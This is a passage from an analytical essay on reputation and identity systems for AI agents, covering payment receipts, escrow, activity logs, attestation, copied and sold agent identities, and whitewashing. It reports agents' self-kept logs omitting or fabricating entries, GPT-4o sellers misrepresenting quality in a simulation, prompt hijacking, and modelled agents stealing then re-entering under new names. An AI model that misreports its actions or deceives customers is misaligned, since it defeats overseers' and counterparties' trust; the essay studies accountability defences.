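If C blames A for refusing B without knowing B's reputation, refusing defectors becomes risky. With q = 0.5, b = 5 and c = 1, A's good reputation is worth 2.5, and refusing B loses it half the time, for an expected loss of 1.25. Helping B costs only 1, so unconditional helpers can spread. If C doesn't blame A, that risk disappears, but defectors also escape blame for refusing honest recipients C doesn't know. A refusal then counts against a donor only if the observer knows that the recipient was good. When errors are rare, q² × b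 must exceed c, which raises the minimum q from 33 to 58 percent for b = 3 and c = 1.

A shared register that stored each recipient's standing would avoid this dilemma, because everyone who read about the refusal would also see the reason for it.

### Receipts and escrow

Payments are the easiest encounters to document. x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for web services. A server answers a request with its price, the client pays, and the server delivers. x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes an extension in which the server signs its offer and later a receipt. The receipt contains the web address requested, the payer's wallet address, the payment network and the time. Anyone can check the signature, so a customer can attach the receipt to a review as proof of purchase.

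The server automatically issues this receipt with any successful response to a paid request, but the receipt has no field for what the response contained. A server that sent an outdated price list would issue the same kind of receipt as one that sent the current list. A server that took the money and never responded would issue no receipt, although the customer might still have the signed offer and a record of the payment.

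*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft Ethereum standard that adds a verdict on the work. The client puts the payment in escrow. The provider submits a reference to the finished work, such as a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. An evaluator chosen at the start then accepts the work, which releases the payment, or rejects it, which refunds the client. The client can also get a refund if nobody decides before the deadline. The draft recommends counting a completed job in the provider's favour and a rejected one either against the provider or not at all, depending on the reason.

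The verdict depends entirely on the evaluator. The client may take this role, and could then reject good work it has already received. The draft warns that a malicious evaluator can decide as it likes, and provides no way to appeal. Even an honest verdict can hide disagreement. In the discussion thread for *ERC-8183* (2026), a developer described an evaluator that consulted three AI models. Two accepted a piece of work, but the evaluator rejected the job because the third found the evidence insufficient. Someone who saw only the outcome wouldn't know that most of the models had approved.

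### Activity logs

An activity log can cover more than paid jobs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning, including plans it rejected. Operators can sign each entry and include in it a hash of the previous one. If someone outside the operator's organization holds a copy of the latest hash, nobody can alter earlier entries unnoticed.

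None of this shows that the log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of a company whose mail server shows four emails with attachments from an agent's account. The agent's signed log lists only three, yet it passes every check. The paper also cites an experiment that introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the logs an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

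Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent's own log cannot establish that the agent always followed a rule, because leaving out a violation doesn't change the other entries. An operator who wants to demonstrate good conduct therefore needs records from someone else. One authenticated violation can be enough to refute a claim that the agent always followed the rule.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a separate component that could supply them. Every action that requires a credential, such as a call to an outside service, has to pass through this component, which signs a record of each one, including those it blocks. An administrator can switch it off, but this leaves a provable gap in the record. Local actions such as file edits don't pass through it, so the agent's software has to report them, and the record labels them as reported that way. Even a complete record might show that an agent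 sent a report without showing whether the report was true.

### Attestation and confidential records

Hardware can provide evidence of which program an agent ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to show that an agent's answers passed through a particular safety filter. The filter's public code and the agent's private code both run in an isolated part of a computer. The hardware computes a hash of the public code and signs it together with a hash of the input and the answer. A user can then compare the signed hashes with those of the published code and the answer received.

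This check caught every simulated attempt to alter the filter, the signed statement or the answer. It made the system about a third slower and required a server that cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104. But the content filter missed 46 percent of unsafe examples, and a malicious developer could study the public code to find ways around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against treating the proof as a guarantee of safety.

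Attestation is still useful because, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out, an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model. *AI Identity* (2026) describes another method, which shows which model produced an output. Neither method shows how well the agent treated a customer, since the same program can do good work in one case and poor work in the next. The method in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) comes closer to showing conduct, because it attests whether an agent's observed actions stayed within limits derived from its authorised job. That could reveal an agent that copied files unrelated to its job, but probably not one that did its assigned work carelessly.

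Some evidence is in records that companies won't publish. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* gives the example of a supplier whose agent claims low emissions and sound finances to a manufacturer it has never dealt with. CCTI, a new research centre with £2.4 million in funding from the British agency ARIA, is developing ways to tie data to its source and then prove statements about the data without revealing it. The supplier could prove that its recorded emissions were below a limit without disclosing the figures. But if its meter was faulty, a valid proof could still support a false claim about its emissions. The centre hypothesises that such proofs would let agents reach agreements they otherwise couldn't.

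### Working code with a hidden defect

Even with all of this evidence, a customer can be wrong about what it bought. Take an agent that orders a program to import documents from compressed archives. The program handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially crafted one write files outside its own folder, an example that comes from Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. The records might show the following:

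| Evidence | What it shows about the job |
|---|---|
| **Payment receipt** | The customer paid and the server responded |
| **Escrow** | The evaluator accepted the file with this hash |
| **Activity log** | The agent wrote the program and ran tests |
| **Attestation** | The agent ran the advertised software |
| **Cryptographic proof** | The provider's confidential records show that every test passed |

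An attacker could still exploit the program even if all of these entries were true, because the payment is just evidence of a sale and the tests cover only what someone thought to test.

Defects like this are common. Wu and colleagues gave six AI models 450 programming tasks based on real vulnerabilities, with instructions that never mentioned security. Between 74 and 91 percent of the solutions worked, depending on the model, but the best model produced code that was both working and secure in 25 percent of tasks. For every model, at least 65 percent of the working solutions failed the security tests. The selection of tasks favoured difficult cases, so this failure rate may well be lower in everyday work. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that agents sometimes write passwords or signing keys directly into otherwise correct code, where reviewers can easily overlook them.

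Security tests would help to a limited extent. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) explains that a failed test guarantees that a vulnerability exists, but code that passes may still be vulnerable to malicious inputs the test didn't cover.

In the earlier models, a hidden defect corresponds to a refusal that observers mistake for help, and an agent that can disguise enough refusals earns more than an honest one. Since some defects are discovered only months later, a reputation system would need to accept corrections long after the payment. The hash in the escrow record could link the defective file to the job, but the verdict under *ERC-8183* is final, so the correction would have to go into a separate record.

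### The cost in privacy

Better evidence usually reveals more about operators and their customers. A collection of x402 receipts, for example, could show a competitor which services a company uses and how often. For privacy, x402 receipts omit the hash of the payment transaction by default, but they include the payer's wallet address. Detailed logs reveal even more, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that they can expose user data, what employees do and how a company's internal systems work. It argues that more logging is not always better, and recommends collecting evidence for a stated purpose, limiting access by role and keeping the evidence only for a justified period.

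Zhao and colleagues suggest that an independent record should contain only the fields needed to check a particular claim. In the email example, the mail server can record the recipient and a hash of the attachment instead of the attachment itself. An auditor can then check, without reading the file, whether someone approved sending it to that recipient. Attestation and cryptographic proofs can also limit disclosure, but they tend to require more resources than an ordinary log entry.

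A reputation system could publish even less, perhaps only the type of job, the outcome and the other party's reputation. But an agent contesting a bad mark might need the underlying details, and so might a customer who suffered harm. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that people who need to question an action should have access to the evidence, and that a correction procedure shouldn't require technical expertise or an account with the provider.

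### One score for different tasks

In the donation game, an agent either helps or refuses, but real agents do varied work, such as translating, writing code and booking freight. One agent may be fast but careless while another is slow but accurate, and a combined score can hide these differences. For example, Zhao and colleagues describe a method for detecting agents with excessive permissions. The method scored 0.65 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1, but its scores on individual data sources ranged from 0.41 to 0.96.

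*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a more detailed shared register in which agents rate tools, data sources and other agents. Besides an overall rating, agents can give separate ratings for accuracy, speed, cost, reliability, safety and two measures of how economically a service uses a language model's resources. They can also label the task and explain their rating. Ratings based on direct use of a service normally get full weight, and those based only on inspecting it get half.

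*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) emphasises that the number of ratings also matters, because the same score means more with a long record behind it. Cairn therefore mixes an agent's average rating with a neutral value of 0.5. With n recent ratings at full weight, the average counts for n/(n + 3) of the result. The average includes one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad one. A single perfect rating gives a score of 0.54, and thirty give 0.93. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, so agents need new good ratings to keep a high score. Cairn also reports a confidence level for each score, which distinguishes an unrated agent from a mediocre one.

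Scoring each kind of task separately leaves fewer ratings behind each score. If an agent has 40 recent ratings, they count for 93 percent of its overall score. If those ratings are spread evenly over eight kinds of task, each kind has only five, which count for 63 percent of the score for that kind. A customer must then choose between an overall score based mostly on other kinds of work and a score based on only a few ratings for the work it needs.

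Marketplaces may make this choice differently. Gatta and colleagues note that ERC-8004, a proposed standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on Ethereum, doesn't specify how to combine feedback. Two marketplaces could read the same entries and disagree about whether an agent is good, which would bring back some of the problems with private opinions.

Evidence about bad agents is especially likely to run out because customers avoid them. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that always gave wrong answers. When customers chose agents at random, Cairn identified the bad ones almost perfectly. When customers dealt only with agents above a minimum score and confidence level, detection fell to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the bad agents got too little work to produce the ratings that would expose them. A register could keep evidence coming in by giving low-rated agents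 small test jobs, though someone would have to pay for them.

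## What a reputation attaches to when agents can be copied and changed

Even perfect evidence of a good or bad deal has to be added to someone's record. This is simple with people, because a person's reputation follows their body. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that AI agents have no bodies and can copy, split and merge. They imagine a home assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection and consults several other companies' agents. Together, the agents end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. Three months later, some of them no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one approved the connection or even how many agents there were.

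A reputation system could attach records to at least five things: the running instance, which is roughly a single session; the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that every copy of the model shares; the whole configuration of weights, instructions and tools; the cryptographic key the agent uses to sign its messages; and the operator.

Take a purchasing agent that buys packaging for a manufacturer and has paid on time in 1,000 deals. The manufacturer moves it to a new version of its model. Later it sells the agent to another company, complete with name, key, memory and instructions. A supplier who looked up the agent would find a different number of past deals depending on where the record was:

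| Record attached to | Before the changes | After the new model version | After the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Running instance** | 1 per session | 0 | 0 |
| **Model weights** | 1,000, mixed with other users' deals | 0 | 0 |
| **Weights, instructions and tools** | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| **Key** | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Operator** | 1,000 | 1,000 | only the new operator's own |

(The table assumes one session per deal and no deals between the update and the sale.)

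### Records of the software

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance by one user and one history of interaction. A record of an instance is useful for the rest of that session. For example, hidden instructions in a supplier's message might hijack the agent in that session only. But the record ends with the session, so a bad mark is too short-lived to deter anyone.

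A reputation record attached to a model's weights predicts behavior that all copies share, such as how often the model misreads a delivery clause. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) distinguishes beliefs about a seller's fixed traits from beliefs about what the seller will choose to do. A supplier can learn something about the model's traits from the record, but not whether a particular operator has told the model to delay payments. If that operator's conduct damages the record, the developer and every other user of the model suffer too.

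The full configuration is a better guide to behaviour because, as the gossip experiments showed, small changes to a prompt can greatly alter how often an agent helps. But operators change prompts and tools all the time. If every edit started a new record, honest operators would hesitate to fix faults, and dishonest ones could get rid of a bad record by changing a word. If edits had no effect on the record, an operator could earn a good one with careful instructions and then replace them. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* that older reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and don't address replaced code.

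Chan and colleagues suggest giving a changed system a new identifier that links to the old one. The supplier would then see that the agent's predecessor had completed 1,000 deals, and would have to decide how much they still count. Suppose the old version failed in one deal in 1,000, and one update in 20 makes the agent fail in one deal in ten. Right after an update, the expected failure rate is about 0.6 percent, six times the old rate, and more evidence about the old version would not lower it. But after the new version completes 30 deals without a failure, the chance that the update was bad falls from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent. This check works for honest faults, but an operator that planned to cheat could easily behave well for 30 deals.

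### Records of the key and the operator

A record attached to a key survives a software update or a sale of the agent, because neither has to change the key. Such a record is easy to maintain but is a weak guide to future behavior, since a valid signature shows only that the sender controls the key, not who the sender is or what software they run. Ratings in Cairn, Chard and colleagues' register, can likewise outlast the software that earned them, because Cairn attaches them to an identifier that the caller supplies.

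*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) argues that a new model can continue an agent's line of succession if the agent's stored identity, memory and authority to continue remain. Two copies may have identical memories and give the same answers about who they are, but only the authorised successor may carry on as that agent. This rule determines which copy can use the agent's name, but not whether the successor will behave like its predecessor. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) proposes a partial test of that behaviour. The test keeps an agent's declared values and commitments fixed, changes the model, and checks whether the agent still acts in line with them. An operator could publish such a test with each update.

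Chan and colleagues warn in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) that attackers could steal agent IDs, and the rightful owner would then get the blame for the thief's deals. Owners might also lend their IDs, although Chan and colleagues expect some reluctance because a borrower could do lasting damage to the owner's reputation.

A record attached to the operator predicts how carefully the operator chooses and tests agents, and whether it pays its debts. The record survives the update because the same people chose the new version. After the sale it stays with the manufacturer, and the new owner has to rely on its own history. This fits the theory of indirect reciprocity best, since the party that decides how to behave also gains or loses the reputation. Its weakness is breadth, since a company may run a reliable purchasing agent and a poor translation agent, and a scandal over one would hurt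 the other. The company can also change owners.

### One record for all copies

When copies of a model share a record, evidence about the model accumulates much faster. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 deals will probably not show up in one agent's 1,000 deals, but 50 copies with 1,000 deals each should reveal about five cases. Suppliers would know what to expect from a copy they had never met, and a new copy would start with the shared record.

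But a shared record weakens each operator's reason to behave well. In the earlier donation game, with b = 3 and c = 1, suppose four companies each run one copy of a model. Donors judge any copy by the last act of one of the four, picked at random. A company whose copy refuses to help saves 1. When its copy next needs help, there is only a one-in-four chance that the donor will judge it by that refusal, so the company can expect to lose 0.75. The other three companies can expect to lose 2.25 between them. The company therefore gains by refusing, although the group loses three times what the company saves.

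If a single company ran all four copies, it would bear the whole loss of 3 and would do better to help. So copies with the same operator can share a record without weakening incentives. Evidence from different operators' copies is useful for judging the model's skill, but a register should keep it separate from evidence of how each operator behaves.

### Buying a good name

An owner who can transfer a record can also sell it. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled firms whose only asset is a name that summarises their reputation. If customers can't see when a name changes owners, there is always an active market for names and no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, explain that bad newcomers also have an interest in buying a good name because, unlike good newcomers, they can't build a reputation by doing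 good work.

Suppliers ship goods to the purchasing agent on credit because of its record. If its name were for sale, an honest company would pay at most perhaps $5,000 for it, since that is what it would cost to start under a new name and pay in advance for a few months. A fraudster who planned to order $50,000 worth of goods and never pay could easily outbid the honest company.

ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard for agent records, would make such a sale easy. As Gatta and colleagues describe it, each agent's identity is an ERC-721 token, the usual format for digital collectibles, and it records the blockchain address that controls the agent. Owners can transfer these tokens, and the feedback is attached to the identity, not to its owner. Gatta and colleagues therefore say that the standard provides a protocol identity but not an economic one, because it doesn't identify anyone who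 can be held accountable.

The blockchain would at least show that the token had moved to a new address. But an owner could instead hand over the secret key, or sell the company that holds it, without suppliers noticing.

Names can keep their value even when customers see the sale. Hakenes and Peitz give the example of German doctors, whose patients notice when somebody new takes over the practice. New doctors still pay more for a practice with many privately insured patients, who bring in higher fees. In the model, good doctors outbid bad ones because a bad doctor would lose many of these patients after one period. Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, also found that customers can keep trusting a name after a visible sale, and that competent firms can set themselves apart by buying a name.

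A bad doctor gets one period of fees before customers find out, while the fraudster gets $50,000 worth of goods. Trade in agent identities is therefore probably less dangerous where deals are small and customers can judge the result immediately.

One argument for this trade is that it gives an operator that is about to close down a reason to behave well until the end. Otherwise the operator has little reason to protect its reputation, which is the same problem as a known last round in the donation game. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) showed that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, so an operator that can sell its name benefits from protecting it. But Filipovich (2000) found several model economies in which trade in names didn't improve outcomes and could make them worse. In *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* (2008), good sellers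 are more likely to be able to sell their trademarks when they retire, but they may earn less from their reputations while they work.

A register could reduce the danger by recording the date of every known sale and update and showing separately how many deals the agent has completed since, though it would miss secret sales.

### Proposals and their status

Chan and colleagues' IDs would let suppliers consult several kinds of record. Each ID has one part for the system and one for the instance, and it can link to safety documents, past incidents and the instances that created the current instance. The incidents can concern a single instance, a user, one version of a system or all versions. To trust an ID, others must be able to check that nobody altered it in transit, that the claimed author issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Users could still avoid some of the links,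 for example by copying an old session's text into a new one by hand.

Other proposals concentrate on binding agents to an accountable operator:

- **Delegation tokens.** Many agents use an employee's own access token, so the logs show the employee as the one who acted. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) recommends an internet standard from 2020 that puts both the person who delegated the task and the agent into one token.
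- **Domain names.** DNSid would give each agent a lasting identity based on an existing domain name, with cryptographic proof. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reports that its developer belongs to a firm that runs domain registries. Owners can sell domain names too, so this wouldn't prevent trade in reputations. (The Agent Name Service also borrows from the web's naming system.)
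- **Binding the code as well.** Zhang and colleagues would bind together the responsible user, the agent's code and an identity on a blockchain. They have measured how much computing a prototype needs, but they haven't deployed the full system.
- **Companies run by AI agents.** Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. Its actions would count in law only if they carried its digital certificate. It would also own money and computing power, so its agents would have something to lose.

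Arbel and colleagues want this last arrangement because agents make many decisions that nobody reviews. They think the law therefore needs lasting entities whose behaviour it can influence directly, as well as accountable owners. They expect voluntary adoption won't be enough.

Binding an agent to an account helps little if one person can open thousands of accounts. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, suggest proof of personhood, which would give each person at most one root credential. They cite Moltbook, a social network for agents, where security researchers found evidence of only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents per person. Comparable checks on people often depend on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, and are hard to do at large scale.

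Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets merchants and banks recognise when an agent rather than the cardholder makes a purchase. But they describe identity registries and reputation mechanisms for open environments as largely immature. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the US intelligence community's chief information officer said in August that federal agencies had no unified identity system for agents.

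The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is still discussing what to standardise. Its working group on OAuth, the system that lets an application act for a user without the user's password, held a series of meetings in September 2026 that were partly about agents. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) cautions that the proposals vary in maturity and that discussing them doesn't make them standards.

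In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that at the IETF's November meeting, the OAuth group and a group on software identity discussed the difference between identifying a program and identifying one running instance of it. Another session dealt with tracing what agents do on someone's behalf. The IETF agenda for that session included scope, use cases and a draft charter, but excluded presentations of draft solutions.

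### The objection from anonymity

Binding agents to people could make those people much easier to track. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The agent's instructions would reveal all of this, much more than a list of the airline websites they visited would. If services could recognise the same person behind different agents, they could combine such details. Chan and colleagues add that governments could force companies to disclose who uses a particular agent, and that services might rank users and unfairly turn some away.

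One reply is that a service often doesn't need to know who the person is. Flanagan points out that an agent can show it is authorized to act without revealing who authorized it. Proof of personhood can also be anonymous, showing that one real person is behind an account but not which one. Chan and colleagues would show a user's identity only to those who need it, such as regulators, and would require IDs mainly for things like large payments. Agents without IDs should still have access to services, though perhaps at a slower rate. The objection is also weaker when the operator is a company, since most companies already trade under a registered name.

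These replies work better for permissions than for reputations. A supplier can check an agent's spending limit without knowing its past, but an agent can build a record only if others can link its deals to each other. One compromise would give each operator a different pseudonym in every marketplace. The purchasing agent's 1,000 deals would then count only in the marketplace where it made them, and an operator that had cheated in one marketplace could enter the next with a clean record.

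## Whitewashing: the price of a fresh start

An operator can shed a bad record without changing marketplaces if it can return to the same one under a new name. This is called whitewashing, and most models of indirect reciprocity rule it out by giving each player one identity for life. In the image-scoring example, a defector earned more per round than a discriminator only until its first refusal. If newcomers start with a good score and the defector can take a new name after every refusal, it keeps earning more in every round, even if every donor knows every score.

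New names are already cheap to register in open markets for AI agents. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) report in *AgentValve* that operators had registered more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchain-based markets by October 2026. Many of these may not belong to working agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that operators often registered agents in batches, and that only 29 percent of agents on Ethereum had a valid registration file.

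### Paying dues

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much cooperation can survive when players can change names freely. In their model, players pair up at random each round and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1, so each gets 1 if both cooperate. Everyone can look up what each name has done. After each round, a fixed share of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

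If players can't change names, they can sustain cooperation by all defecting for one round against anyone who has just misbehaved. This threat doesn't work when players can change names freely, because a player can defect, gain 1, and return as a newcomer whom everybody treats well. Threatening that everyone will defect forever after the first defection would work in theory, but then a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation for the whole population.

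Cooperation survives if newcomers have to accept worse treatment than veterans. When a newcomer meets a veteran with a clean record, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran is allowed to defect. Two veterans cooperate with each other, as do two newcomers. Cheating is no longer worthwhile, because a cheat that takes a new name has to accept the worse treatment again.

Friedman and Resnick set the dues at the lowest level that deters cheating. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, veterans need to collect dues in about 58 percent of rounds. They collect from honest newcomers too, because nobody can tell an honest newcomer from a cheat with a new name. An honest newcomer can expect to lose about 1.05 in its first round and to get back about 0.53 later, when it collects dues from others. Over an average stay of ten rounds, it earns 9.47 instead of 10.

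Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, no arrangement does much better than one in which newcomers give up some of their payoff to veterans as dues. Veterans must earn enough more than newcomers to make a name worth keeping, and this transfer creates the gap with the least waste. Collecting dues only after a round in which somebody defected would rarely spare newcomers. With 1,000 players and an error rate of 1 percent, about ten players make a mistake in each round, and a round without any mistakes almost never happens.

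The proof also counts against the common practice of giving newcomers only small jobs at first. A discount on a full-sized job transfers value from the newcomer to the customer, while a smaller job leaves some useful work undone without benefiting anyone.

People on the early internet put newcomers at a disadvantage. Traders of *Magic* cards expected the person without a reputation to send their card first. Newcomers can also face suspicion. After a teenager posed as the parent of a premature baby in an online support group of about 400 members, the group began checking that people really were such parents, which put some newcomers off.

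Charging newcomers dues deters cheating only if the dues are high enough, and people may set them too low. In *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, Wibral (2014) had students play 20 rounds as buyers and sellers. A buyer could send a seller up to 10 units, which the experimenter tripled, and the seller decided how much to return. The buyer then rated the seller. In one version, sellers could erase their ratings and appear new. New players also joined from time to time, so that buyers couldn't tell whether a seller without ratings was really new.

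When sellers could erase their ratings, buyers sent less, especially to new sellers, and sellers returned a smaller share. Buyers still made a profit on what they sent, so the market didn't collapse. But sellers divided into those who kept their name and dealt fairly and those who repeatedly cheated and changed names. The cheats earned more, whereas cheating didn't pay when sellers couldn't change names.

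### What an old name was worth on eBay

In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured how much a seller loses by starting again under a new name. One of them, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a score above 2,000 with a single negative rating. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his own name and which to sell under one of seven new names. He provided the same service under every name.

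Buyers were willing to pay 8.1 percent more to the old name, or about $1.23 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. The old name sold 63 percent of its lots, and the new ones sold 56 percent. The new names collected up to 17 positive ratings each during the experiment, but this didn't measurably narrow the gap.

Some of the premium may have come from returning customers, who made up a larger share of the bidders when the seller used the old name. This makes it harder to tell how much the public score was worth. But a seller who changes names loses those customers too, so the whole 8.1 percent counts towards the price of a fresh start.

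That price was low. A seller who took a new name would lose about $123 over 100 lots sold at the median price, plus some missed sales. Since eBay buyers usually paid first, a dishonest seller could recover the $123 by taking the money for nine lots and sending nothing. Resnick and colleagues don't claim that the premium was large enough to deter cheating.

In a smaller follow-up with 35 pairs, they gave some of the new names one or two negative ratings. Those names sold 14 lots, compared with 16 for new names without negatives, and prices didn't differ measurably either. Most buyers probably looked only at the net score in the listing, so a new seller with a complaint or two would have had little reason to change names.

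Resnick and colleagues suggest that eBay may have stayed fairly honest partly because becoming a seller took time and skill, which discouraged dishonest people. That protection would be much weaker against an operator whose software can open a new shop by itself.

### When a restart pays

Suppose an established agent earns 10 a job, while a newcomer earns 2 a job for its first 20 jobs. An agent that takes a new name gives up 8 on each of 20 jobs, so a restart costs 160. Now suppose the agent gets a chance to take 200 on top of its usual fee, perhaps by keeping a customer's deposit. If it cheats and starts again under a new name, it ends up 40 better off. To prevent this, the marketplace could demand a stake of more than 40 that the agent forfeits if it cheats.

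If such chances are common, the agent can exploit them repeatedly. It does 20 jobs well for 40 in total, collects 210 on the next one, changes its name and begins again. It earns 250 for every 21 jobs, whereas an honest agent with an established name would earn 210. Each time, customers would see a perfect record made up entirely of deserved ratings.

These figures do not discount later income. The agent gets the 200 at once but bears the cost of the restart gradually, so discounting makes cheating more attractive. If income loses 1 percent of its value for each job the agent has to wait, the restart costs about 144 and the stake must exceed 56. At 5 percent per job, the restart costs about 98 and the stake must exceed 102.

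An operator about to leave the market doesn't care what a restart would cost, so only a stake above 200 would deter it. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cabral and Hortaçsu which found that eBay sellers received 44 percent more negative feedback before they left.

### Why a better reputation can make theft more tempting

The 200 in this example doesn't depend on the agent's reputation. But customers entrust more to agents they trust more, and Gatta and colleagues build their model around this.

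An agent's reputation in the model has a level, which is how good its ratings are, and a maturity, which is how much evidence supports them. Both run from 0 to 1, and demand for the agent grows with both. In the version that Gatta and colleagues simulate, demand is the square root of level times maturity. An agent with a level of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.1 gets 30 percent of the maximum demand, while one with 0.9 on both gets 90 percent.

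In each period, the agent either works honestly or steals. If it works honestly, it earns a fee on the business it handles and decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its later ratings. If it steals, it takes a large share of what customers entrusted to it, pays a fixed cost to re-enter the market, and starts again with level and maturity close to zero.

Gatta and colleagues derive an exact solution for the limiting case in which reputations hardly change, so a thief's reputation stays near the bottom permanently. The table applies this solution to an agent that would handle $1,000 per period with a perfect reputation. The fee is 6 percent, a thief can take 70 percent, re-entry costs $50, and income loses 10 percent of its value with each period of waiting. The last two columns add a stake of 10 percent of the business handled. Locking up the stake costs the agent 3 percent of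 it per period.

| Business per period | Honest work | Theft and restart | Honest work with stake | Theft and restart with stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$300** | $180 | $165 | $171 | $135 |
| **$1,000** | $600 | $655 | $570 | $555 |

Without a stake, the agent with $300 of business stays honest, but the one with $1,000 steals, even though it gives up nearly all its future income. The threshold is about $446 of business, below which re-entry costs more than the agent gains by stealing.

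A better reputation raises both the income the agent would lose and the amount it can steal. In this example, each dollar of business is worth 60 cents in present and future fees but 70 cents to a thief, so the temptation to steal grows with reputation. If income lost only 5 percent of its value per period, the fees on each dollar would be worth $1.20. Reputation would then deter theft, since the agent with $1,000 of business would gain $1,200 from honesty and only about $661 from theft. A market with high fees and patient operators can therefore rely on reputation much more than one where agents handle large sums for a small commission.

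The thief in this calculation has to start again from nothing. Gatta and colleagues also consider a thief that keeps its name and takes one bad rating, and find that this generally makes theft worthwhile for more agents. If a register averaged ratings, an agent with thousands of good ones could steal once with little effect on its score, so it wouldn't need a new name. To deter this, the register would have to count serious misconduct as much more than one bad rating.

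### What stakes cost

With the 10 percent stake, honest work pays better for both agents in the table. But the stake costs the larger agent $3 per period, or 5 percent of its fees, even if it never cheats. This cost depends on what else the agent could do with the money. If locking it up cost 10 percent per period, a stake of 60 percent of the business handled would use up the entire fee, leaving no profit from honest work. Gatta and colleagues leave such extreme stakes to future work, but suspect they could cause more cheating. They suggest paying interest on stakes or accepting assets that have few other uses.

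Stakes can also lower the quality of honest work, because an agent that makes less profit from each customer has less reason to spend money on better ratings. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft.

A stake deters only misconduct that someone can prove before the agent gets its money back. Lei and colleagues tested deposits in a simulated market where GPT-4o ran both the buyers and the sellers. Sellers knew the true quality of their products and could advertise a higher one. With ratings alone, they often misrepresented quality. In another version, they could attach a deposit to a claim, and a buyer who had received something worse could pay a small fee to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. This reduced deception and left the market better off overall. But the conditions were favourable, because buyers learned the true quality right after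 the purchase. For software, which can have hidden security flaws, the deposit might have to stay locked for months, which would multiply its cost to honest sellers.

Another approach is to limit how much an agent can steal. Zhang and colleagues propose a payment system in which trust between agents has a maximum monetary value, and a payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller. Negative feedback from the buyer permanently uses up the trust behind that payment. In the example with the 20 cheap jobs, an agent that could never steal more than 160 would gain nothing from cheating and starting again. But it also couldn't accept larger jobs that it would have done honestly.

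### Entry fees and names issued once

Friedman and Resnick's simplest remedy is to replace dues with an entry fee for each name. If the fee is high enough, everyone can treat newcomers well from the start. In the example, newcomers could earn the full 10 from their first job if a name cost more than 200. Unlike a stake, a fee needs no central authority to decide who has cheated, because an agent pays again for each new name, whatever it did under the old one.

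In principle, an entry fee wastes nothing if the players share the proceeds, but those who stay only briefly won't get their money back, and others might stay longer just to collect their share. If the marketplace keeps the fees, people who expect to gain little from joining stay away.

Differences in wealth make it hard to find a suitable fee. Friedman and Resnick consider a market in which a given sum matters a hundred times more to poor players than to rich ones. If players stay ten rounds on average, the fee would have to be about 111 to stop a rich player from defecting and buying a new name. A poor player, who can expect to earn only 10 from full cooperation, would never pay that much. A fee that poor players could afford would be too low to deter rich ones from defecting.

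Their preferred remedy is an intermediary that checks each applicant's identity and certifies one pseudonym per person for a given marketplace. A cryptographic method called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the pseudonym without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Nobody has to use a certified pseudonym, but other players defect against anyone who doesn't. Newcomers who do use one can be trusted immediately, since they can't get a second one.

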